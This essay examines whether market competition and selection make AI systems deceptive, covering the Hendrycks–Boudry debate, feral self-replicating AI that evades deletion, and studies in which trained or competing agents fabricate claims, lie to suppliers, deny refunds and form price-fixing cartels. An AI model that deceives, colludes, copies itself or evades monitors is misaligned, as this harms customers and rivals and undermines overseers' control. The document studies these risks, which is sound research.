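Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal wealth and bet on a fair coin in proportion to their beliefs. Ann knows the coin is fair, but Bob thinks heads has a 60% chance. If they are equally patient, Bob has about 13% as much as Ann after 50 heads and 50 tails. But if Bob is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98 to Ann's 0.95, he has 2.9 times as much as Ann after the same flips, despite his mistake.

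When people can't bet on everything, markets may not favour accuracy even among equally patient people. Someone who overestimates the return on an investment may save more, and so grow richer than someone who judges it correctly. Blume and Easley also showed in a 1992 paper that, when savings rates are fixed, an accurate person can lose to a less accurate one whose investments happen to be closer to those that make wealth grow fastest.

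The formula does not depend on what Ann and Bob want the money for. Under these conditions, the market selects against impatience and error, but a patient miser has no advantage over an equally patient philanthropist who waits to give the money away.

### Winning now and enjoying it later

Carl Shulman made a similar reply to the space scenario in 2012. Colonists who love music can launch their seeds as fast as anyone else and play music afterwards, so they don't fall behind. If a star will shine for another five billion years, waiting 500 years uses up only one ten-millionth of that time.

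The AI researcher Paul Christiano later called a general version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with other goals control 1%. People can use their share to copy whatever the AI systems do to gain influence, so they might hope to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that she need not lose because she could use any winning strategy her opponent had.

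This works for values that people can postpone. It fails for values that cost something at every step. The table compares a group that starts with 99% of all resources and pays once for its values with a group that grows one percentage point a year more slowly because of them:

| Cost of the group's values | Share after 100 years | After 460 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its resources, once | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
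| One percentage point of growth, every year | 97.3% | 50% | 0.4% |

A wish to fill the galaxy with music belongs in the first row if the music can wait until the competition ends. A refusal to deceive or exploit others is harder to postpone because it rules out some winning strategies. Rest and family life are hard to postpone for people who will die before the competition ends. Consciousness may be the hardest case. If unconscious programs do the same work more efficiently, as in Bostrom's first scenario, and beings replace themselves with such programs, no conscious being will be left to benefit from winning.

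The waiting may also never end. If a colony must keep using all its resources for defence, it will never have any left for music. This is less of a problem if defence is much easier than attack. People who compete for generations may also come to want different things, or their rivals may persuade them to.

Christiano discussed several ways his assumption could fail. One is that people are fragile in ways machines are not. An AI system might threaten to make the air unbreathable, and people couldn't copy that strategy because they need the air themselves.

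So patient people can keep many of their goals under competition, but not every scruple about how they pursue them. How much they lose depends on whether their values keep putting them at a disadvantage and whether anything, such as spare resources or law, lets them continue to bear it.

### Are AI systems wild or domesticated?

Dan Hendrycks applied the evolutionary argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some are more successful, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expected competition to make companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to the most effective systems, which would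 tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), replied that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. The traits that selection favors therefore depend on who selects, and people still decide which AI systems to build, copy and discard. Boudry and Friederich expect selfishness to evolve if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources. They also stress that a domesticated system can be dangerous, since an army might breed an AI to be lethal.

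The two sides partly mean different things by "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats Hendrycks's argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. By that definition, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor is selfish. For Boudry and Friederich, a selfish AI is one that wants to continue existing whatever its designers want. A company that always chose the most useful system could easily produce the first kind without producing the second.

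Boudry and Friederich also point to aviation, which became safer while airlines competed. But passengers choose the airline and die if it crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose safe ones. Competition had the opposite effect in emissions testing, where people other than the customer breathe the fumes. Whether AI is more like aviation or emissions testing will vary with the product and the law.

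### The exchange of 2026

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. It warns that AI may soon move from the first to the second. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the researchers argue that cattle and maize breeders selected for traits that had no effect on the breeders' control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which helps a system deceive people and escape.

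Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. However, skill at chess wouldn't help a program escape even if it had that desire, whereas a general AI agent's skills would.

Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million programs are loose on the internet, and one of them is a variant that is harder to delete. In each round, every program replaces itself with 50 copies, and then defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the variant's. Ordinary programs halve in number each round, while the variant multiplies by five. After six rounds there are on average about 15,600 of each, and from then on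 the variant outnumbers the ordinary programs. Boudry accepts this argument for feral AI, but he expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never produced a true catastrophe.

They disagree more about how close this is. Müller and colleagues, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare failures. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests.

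In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour, without knowing any genetics. He thinks that an AI's apparent deception is mostly imitation of human writing, because fooling people doesn't make an AI more likely to be copied. This is doubtful wherever developers keep the systems that score best on tests, since a system that scores well by deception is then more likely to be copied. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that selection can change AI agents' behaviour even when the agents have no information about what the market rewards.

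Despite all this, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Müller and colleagues also want to prevent.

### What would prove each side wrong

Hendrycks's claim would be in doubt if many generations of AI systems competed hard and the ones that spread were no more deceptive or power-seeking than the ones that failed. This evidence would be stronger if it came from markets where deception is profitable and hard to detect, because Hendrycks accepts that competition can improve safety when customers demand it.

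Boudry has said that in a genuine Darwinian case, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, pass on their deceptiveness, and succeed because of it. If that happened while developers were trying to select against deception, domestication would have failed. One deceptive model wouldn't be enough, because developers might retrain it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer can respond this way, though OpenAI paused only after its systems had escaped.

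The warning from Müller and colleagues would look exaggerated if developers kept reliable control over how systems reproduce as those systems became more intelligent, or if self-copying agents escaped and defenders removed them without breeding more resistant ones. They could still defend precaution, since they think the possible harm is too great to wait for proof.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a system has become able to evolve. Measurements could include how often agents copy themselves without permission, how much the copies vary, and whether variants that escape deletion become more common. Scores on deception tests are less useful here. Boudry cites a report that newer models score higher on tests of following human intentions, but successful domestication and selection for passing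 tests would both produce that result.

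## Do agents trained or selected to win become deceptive?

Boudry disagrees with Müller's group, partly about whether deceptive AI systems are more likely to be copied than honest ones. Developers usually reward sales, clicks or test scores rather than deception itself, and deception may or may not increase with these. Economics and biology each have a simple account of what happens to a trait that nobody rewards.

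### How an unrewarded trait changes

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for one task can draw their effort away from another. Teachers paid for their pupils' test scores, for instance, may spend less time on whatever the tests don't measure.

Suppose a shop assistant divides her effort between selling and checking that what she tells customers is true. She earns a commission on each unit of selling effort and values each unit of checking at 6 for its own sake. With s units of selling and h of checking, her effort costs her s²/2 + h²/2 + ksh, where k is positive if work on one task makes the other more tiring. Her best choices are:

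| How the tasks interact | Commission of 6: selling, checking | Commission of 9: selling, checking |
|---|---|---|
| They compete for effort (k = 0.5) | 4, 4 | 8, 2 |
| They don't affect each other (k = 0) | 6, 6 | 9, 6 |
| Each makes the other easier (k = −0.5) | 12, 12 | 16, 14 |

A higher commission halves a saleswoman's fact-checking if it competes with selling for her time, but increases it if knowing the facts helps her sell. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure a second task, such as fact-checking, may do best to pay a fixed wage.

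The shop assistant decides how to spend her effort, but selection can change an unrewarded trait without anyone deciding anything. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold made the relevant equation a standard tool in 1983. If selection acts directly only on trait 1, the average of trait 2 changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z_2 = \mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2) \times \beta_1,$$

where β₁ is the proportional increase in offspring from one more unit of trait 1, and the covariance measures how far the inherited parts of the two traits rise and fall together. Trait 2 is then a correlated trait. Suppose one more point of persuasiveness brings a seller 10% more imitators. If persuasiveness and the number of false claims have a covariance of 0.5, false claims rise by 0.05 per generation. If the covariance is −0.5, they fall by the same amount.

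Competition for sales produces more deception if the deceptive versions sell more than the honest ones. Whether they do can differ from one market to another, and researchers can measure it.

### A market that charged for words

Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market experiment in which a trait that had no price changed a great deal. Twenty copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, agents paid 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for mistakes but 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

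The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the first market, or answers of no more than 100 tokens in the second. At the start, an average agent would have gone bankrupt within about five rounds in either market.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a version that had no payments and replaced two random agents per round:

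| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No payments | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Accuracy fell sharply in the second market, even though wrong answers earned no more than right ones. Claude does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, and the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Prompts with phrases such as "no reasoning, no steps shown" saved money but made the answers less accurate.

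Rewriting a prompt may itself change behaviour, so the version without payments helps separate that effect from the effect of selection. Accuracy in that version rose to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that rewritten prompts tended to become more thorough. Selection therefore probably explains only the gap between 67% and 94% in the first market, not the whole rise from 37%. In the second market, selection seems to have overcome a drift in the opposite direction.

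This experiment shows drift in a trait the market didn't reward, not deception. The agents didn't know what the market rewarded, received no feedback and had nobody to mislead. A customer who relied on their answers without checking would still have suffered. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose a correlation they already knew about, so the result doesn't show how often winning and dishonesty go together.

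### Training models to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested directly whether training models to win makes them deceptive. They trained two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

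Training worked as follows:

1. A model wrote two messages about each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personas, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each gave their thoughts and chose a message.
3. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of them preferred.
4. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each of the 20 thought about the two messages.

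El and Zou then had the trained models compete against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items. GPT-4o judged each message for several kinds of harm. In the table, "unsupported claims" means misrepresentation in the sales task and figures that don't appear in the source in the election and social media tasks. "Other harm" means populist language in the election task and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in the social media task.

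| Task and model | Training | Win rate against untrained model | Unsupported claims, before and after | Other harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection | 50.1% | 0.91%, 1.43% | |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% | |
| Sales, Llama | Rejection | 56.3% | 2.28%, 2.41% | |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% | |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection | 52.4% | 5.70%, 6.97% | 26.69%, 30.01% |
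| Elections, Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70%, 7.23% | 26.69%, 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | Rejection | 54.2% | 5.08%, 6.41% | 23.02%, 24.45% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08%, 6.41% | 23.02%, 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Rejection | 55.4% | 1.66%, 3.97% | 1.60%, 1.69% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% | 1.60%, 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | Rejection | 52.8% | 7.78%, 6.64% | 0.98%, 1.24% |
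| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% | 0.98%, 1.37% |

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs some of these numbers wrongly. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% increase comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from Llama with text feedback, where sales rose by 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's increases in harm. Llama's increases were 26.2% for unsupported figures and 8.5% for populism.

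On social media, Qwen gained 7.5 points with text feedback, while the share of its posts with unsupported figures rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. The share of Llama's posts with unsupported figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also won more often.

El and Zou's standard deviations come from running the judge three times, so they leave out random variation in the messages each model wrote. If we treat each message as an independent draw, Qwen's increase in harm on social media is about four standard errors with text feedback and about three with rejection fine-tuning. No other increase reaches two standard errors, though Llama's decrease with text feedback barely does. Still, harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, which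 would be unlikely if training had no effect.

The measures are also rough. The judge counted any number missing from the source as disinformation, even if it was true. But it did catch real errors, such as a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, and a sales pitch that called a watch case silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

### How much of the winning came from deception?

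The extra pitches that the judge considered misleading can't explain most of the extra sales. Llama with text feedback won 5.9 percentage points more often than chance, but the share of its pitches that the judge considered misleading rose by only 0.3 points. Even if each extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, these pitches would explain less than a tenth of the gain. For Qwen on social media, they would explain less than half. Exaggerations that the judge missed may account for some of the rest.

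El and Zou also tested whether real people preferred the trained model's writing. They showed 49 pairs of Llama's sales pitches to two groups, each with 19 valid respondents. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people. It is weaker evidence about deception, because El and Zou didn't compare accurate pitches with misleading ones.

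In a repeat of the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the models gained even more in most cases. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populism by 19%. Unsupported figures in elections didn't change, and dangerous encouragement fell by 6%. Persuasiveness and dishonesty don't have to grow at the same rate. Qwen with text feedback gained 7.8 points in sales, up from 0.5 with the first audience, while its increase in misrepresentation shrank from 40% to 6%.

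### Competition or just more training?

Fine-tuning can make a model less truthful regardless of what the training rewards. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that models trained on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became less truthful. But models trained on the same amount of Reddit text showed a similar decline, so the effect wasn't specific to Moltbook.

El and Zou compared their trained models only with the untrained ones. They could have separated the effect of winning from that of fine-tuning by training another copy on a randomly chosen message from each pair, or on the losing one. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the harm came from competition. Qwen's sales results are a reason for caution. After rejection fine-tuning, it won no more often than before, but misrepresentation rose by 57% (from about 9 pitches to 15).

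Choosing the winner of two posts can at most double the share that contain an unsupported figure. Untrained Qwen's share was 1.66%, so even if posts with such a figure always beat posts without one, at most 3.3% of winners would contain one. A model that exactly imitated the winners would therefore stay at or below 3.3%, but Qwen reached 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning. The difference is small enough to be luck, since the starting rate is based on 17 posts, but fine-tuning itself could also have made the model invent more numbers.

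### When the reward is another party's belief

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two. They trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher reward. A model played the prosecutor in real criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, to convict. The prosecutor had a list of the evidence that the juror couldn't see. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

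When a juror started at a probability of 10%, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model raised it by 49 percentage points and the untrained 8-billion-parameter model by 37. After 100 steps of training, both raised it by 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six, although the prompt told the models to be honest. The trained models also fabricated more when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

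Wei and colleagues then measured something close to the covariance in the selection equation. They sorted the arguments in 8,800 conversations into 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned because those strategies distorted facts or pressured the juror. After adjusting for differences between cases, models and prompts, they found that giving false information, misrepresenting evidence and simply telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with persuading the juror. Some honest strategies, including logical appeals, were also associated with success.

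Deception was associated with winning in this game. The connection may be weaker with other listeners, since a human juror might resent being told what to believe, and an opposing lawyer could point out that a witness never said what the prosecutor claimed. Wei and colleagues' game had no rival players, so their result concerns training for persuasion rather than competition itself.

When a penalty for misaligned strategies was subtracted from the reward, training reduced their use. The model, the cases and the learning method were the same, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the rise in fabrication. *Moloch's Bargain* doesn't include this kind of comparison.

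The models didn't always identify their own fabrications as false, so some of the fabrication wasn't deception in the ordinary sense. Wei and colleagues showed models claims that the models had invented and asked whether each was a fact about the case. The more training a model had received, the more often it accepted the same set of false claims as true. Models also made this mistake more often when asked during the trial than outside it.

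### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also change its strategy while the underlying model stays the same. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent knew its own true costs and abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the bidders' statements with the truth.

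These are the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Model | Win rate, before and after | Turns with a falsehood, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8%, 44% | 52%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4%, 20% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2%, 32% | 44%, 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 64%, 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10%, 40% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4%, 36% | 54%, 70% |

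Both columns rose for every model. But the agents had told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before they rewrote their instructions, so they were mostly deceptive already and became more so. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their design can't establish that. They would need to test whether a few honest bidders could invade a population of deceivers, but in their experiment one agent rewrote its instructions once.

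The setting also gave deception a large advantage. In the published example, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly promise both. The client judges bidders partly by whether they explicitly promise to meet its requirements, and it never finds out whether the winner delivered. This removes the incentive that keeps Klein and Leffler's sellers honest, which is that customers who discover cheating don't come back.

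Some published figures are hard to reconcile. The "before" results come from sessions in which each bidder speaks once. The share of sessions with a falsehood and the share of turns with one should then be identical, but for Qwen they are 88% and 52%. The two bidders' win rates in these sessions also add up to at most 16%, although the client was told to pick one of them. In longer sessions the win rates add up to 100%, and agents that had rewritten nothing already won between 16% and 80% of the time. The rise in win rates may therefore be partly due to how the sessions ran.

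Ying and colleagues also tried steering the rewriting towards honesty, with three of the models and ten scenarios. Gemini won every contract despite this guidance. But Gemini and Kimi still included a falsehood in about 40% of their turns, and they made more false claims per session than agents without the guidance (over 5, compared with about 3.7). In nine new scenarios, strategies developed with this guidance did worse than strategies developed with encouragement to deceive. Qwen won six of the nine contracts with the first kind and all nine with the second. The difference is only three contracts, and both kinds of agent were deceptive.

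### Training to win with less deception

Wei and colleagues tested several ways of making their prosecutor models more honest. Before training, describing the forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced their use by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Teaching the models from honest examples helped more. Both effects faded once training again rewarded only persuasion. Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it anyway.

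Teaching the models to recognise fabricated claims didn't solve the problem either. They became almost perfect at it but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The training made them better at checking claims but gave them no stronger reason to act on what they found.

The penalty worked better because it changed what paid. It took 0.3 off the reward for each misaligned strategy that a judge model detected, so a lie was worthwhile only if it raised the juror's probability of convicting by more than 30 points. After 200 steps of training, the results were:

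| Training with a penalty | Fall in misaligned strategies (4 and 8 billion parameters) | Gain in persuasion (4 and 8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples first | 57%, 55% | 27%, 26% |
| Honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini first | 72%, 61% | 31%, 49% |

Both models became more persuasive and less manipulative, with pressure on the juror falling more than distortion of the facts. But training for persuasion alone had made them about 76% and 132% more persuasive, so honesty greatly reduced the gain in this game. The honest examples seem to have helped by showing the models good arguments they wouldn't have found by themselves.

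These falls may be somewhat overstated, because the same model imposed the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies. If it catches only half of all lies, the expected penalty for a lie is 0.15 instead of 0.3, and training favours the lies it tends to miss. Müller and colleagues' warning about imperfect control also applies here.

Competitive writing doesn't always need false claims. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a system that writes marketing text for homes. It establishes the facts before adapting the style to the reader. Potential home buyers preferred its text to human experts' text 70% of the time, and the two were about equally accurate. This comparison doesn't rule out that a version free to invent details would have done better.

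Larger models remain mostly untested. El and Zou fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and found that it gained up to 8 points in sales, but they reported only its win rates, not its honesty. OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to train it on election material. Wei and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their findings hold for larger models. Ying and colleagues used some of the leading models of 2025, but they rewrote prompts, which is a much weaker intervention than training.

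A penalty for lying is also harder to apply in a real market, where nobody has a complete list of the evidence. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes lowering a seller's reputation in response to complaints, so that a marketplace wouldn't need to know which claims are true. Its test market covers 3,350 brands and almost 800,000 products, and its planned tests include sellers who try to game the system and unreliable complaints. Buyers can complain only about what they eventually discover, so this penalty should work better against false claims about what a watch case is made of than against false claims about how long it will last.

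## What do AI agents do when they compete with one another?

In most of those studies, training or rewritten instructions changed the agents in response to a contest. Other researchers have existing models compete without changing them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on running businesses, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, set prices and answer customers. It also pays $2 a day for the location, and is eliminated if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

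The instructions reproduced in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tell the model to maximise its profits and bank balance, and state that only the final balance counts. Some of the simulated suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and unhappy customers ask for refunds.

In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance. A price agreement that raises every seller's profit equally helps an agent whose goal is to make more money, but not one whose only goal is to finish first. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the Arena goal as making more money than the other models, while the published instructions for the solo version make the agent's own balance the goal.

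### Cheating with and without rivals

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, some agents ran a machine alone and others shared a market with three rivals. The researchers neither told the agents to cut ethical or legal corners nor forbade them to.

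Agents denied refunds by calling defects normal variation, invented company policies to avoid handling returns, and agreed with competitors to fix prices. Three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

The agents also paid for every token they used, so thinking cost them money. In their reasoning logs, they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without reading them properly. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, a similar charge made answers less accurate because bankrupt agents were replaced. Here, the agents economised on their own within a single run.

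Apart from forming cartels, much of the agents' misconduct doesn't require rivals. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), several of the clearest lies come from solo runs. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier it was paying $1.00, a price the first had refused to give it. The second supplier matched the false price.

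Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This matters because models often misremember prices.

Agents also seem to face few consequences for cheating customers in this simulation. Andon Labs says that sales depend on things like price, weather, season and the day of the week, but doesn't list the seller's reputation. If refusing a refund doesn't reduce later sales, the agents are like Klein and Leffler's sellers when buyers never discover the cheating. An agent whose only goal is a larger balance then has no reason to pay refunds.

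### Did the cheats earn more?

Andon Labs reports both how much the models earned alone and how they behaved:

| Model | Average final balance, solo | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
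| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

The most successful model, GPT-6 Astra, was the honest one, so a model doesn't have to lie to do well. But this doesn't show that lying is unprofitable, because GPT-6 Astra may just be better at running a business. A better test would compare the same model with and without permission to lie.

Results from successive Claude models give some evidence that honest agents earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and fewer cartels, but Opus 4.8 also performed worse. Opus 5.5 likewise gave up cartels and earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but that drop is smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average. The drop was also measured in solo runs, where cartels were impossible, so giving them up can't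 explain it.

The $11,182 for Opus 5 is also a solo result. In an Arena round on 24 July 2026, it came second with about $7,000, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $7,400 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 about $3,200. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals and made up supplier bids. The agents could complain to management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

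### Cartels that come and go

Claude models have fixed prices most often in these reports, but their behaviour has changed quickly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they badly needed stock. Sending a rival to an expensive supplier is extractive if the rival loses more than the adviser gains.

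Opus 4.8 had behaved better than earlier models, but the next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate that competitor's prices. Opus 5 later took part in cartels in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it.

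All of this happened within a few months, in versions of the same kind of market, so Anthropic's training of each model probably explains more of the change than the market's incentives do. But the opponents also differed between rounds. Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which didn't collude either, so it may have had less reason to collude than Opus 5 did.

It isn't clear how real the business seemed to these agents. TechFeed reported that in the July round they knew their rivals were AI systems. A model that thinks it is playing a game may treat a false quote like a bluff in poker, in which case the results overstate how willing it would be to lie to a real supplier. But a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, and then the results would understate it.

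### Language models in Axelrod's tournament

In the vending simulations, the researchers had to decide what counts as misconduct. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each move is either cooperation or defection, which makes comparison easier. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each.

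Most of the tournaments started with 24 players, two copies each of ten traditional strategies and two language models. Everyone played everyone else over five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase got more copies in the next. The prompt told the models to maximise their total score and gave the chance (10%, 25% or 75%) that a match would end after each round.

These chances give the models quite different incentives. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. With a 25% chance of ending after each round, a match averages four rounds (ignoring the tournament's limit of 30). Steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, or 12 on average. Steady defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 8 on average. With a 75% chance, cooperation averages only 4 points and defection 5.3, so defection scores higher even against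 the harshest retaliation.

Payne and Alloui-Cros found a characteristic style for each company's models:

- Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors.
- OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which went very badly for them in hostile environments.
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, was the most willing to restore cooperation. It cooperated even more than OpenAI's model but did better when the two were compared.

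In one tournament, Gemini drove out all but one of its rivals, including OpenAI's model. Otherwise the language models almost always survived, which Payne and Alloui-Cros take as evidence of considerable strategic ability. But survival wasn't a very demanding test. The researchers multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded the result. Before a final adjustment that kept the total at 24 copies, a strategy with two copies disappeared in a single phase only if it scored less than half the average. They also ran each of the four main combinations of model and match length only once.

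The models' stated reasons often mentioned how long the match might last and what the opponent was likely to do, but they weren't always good reasons. In one match with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini defected in round four because its opponent had "defected twice and cooperated once" and seemed likely to defect again. The opponent was generous tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and defects only in reply to a defection. Gemini must therefore have defected in the first two rounds and was treating the retaliation it had provoked as a sign of hostility.

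### Asking models to write a strategy

These were small models even in 2025. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer ones with a method that Willis and colleagues had introduced. The models wrote complete strategies instead of choosing each move, and the strategies were then turned into code. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Agents with these three attitudes then competed in simulated populations of 12. In each match, an agent played a random strategy from the set that matched its attitude.

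Each simulation ran until only one attitude was left. The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive across 500 runs per condition. An "aggressive majority" means that eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, and "mistakes" means that 10% of moves were flipped at random.

| Author of the strategies | Equal numbers | Equal numbers, mistakes | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, mistakes |
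|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

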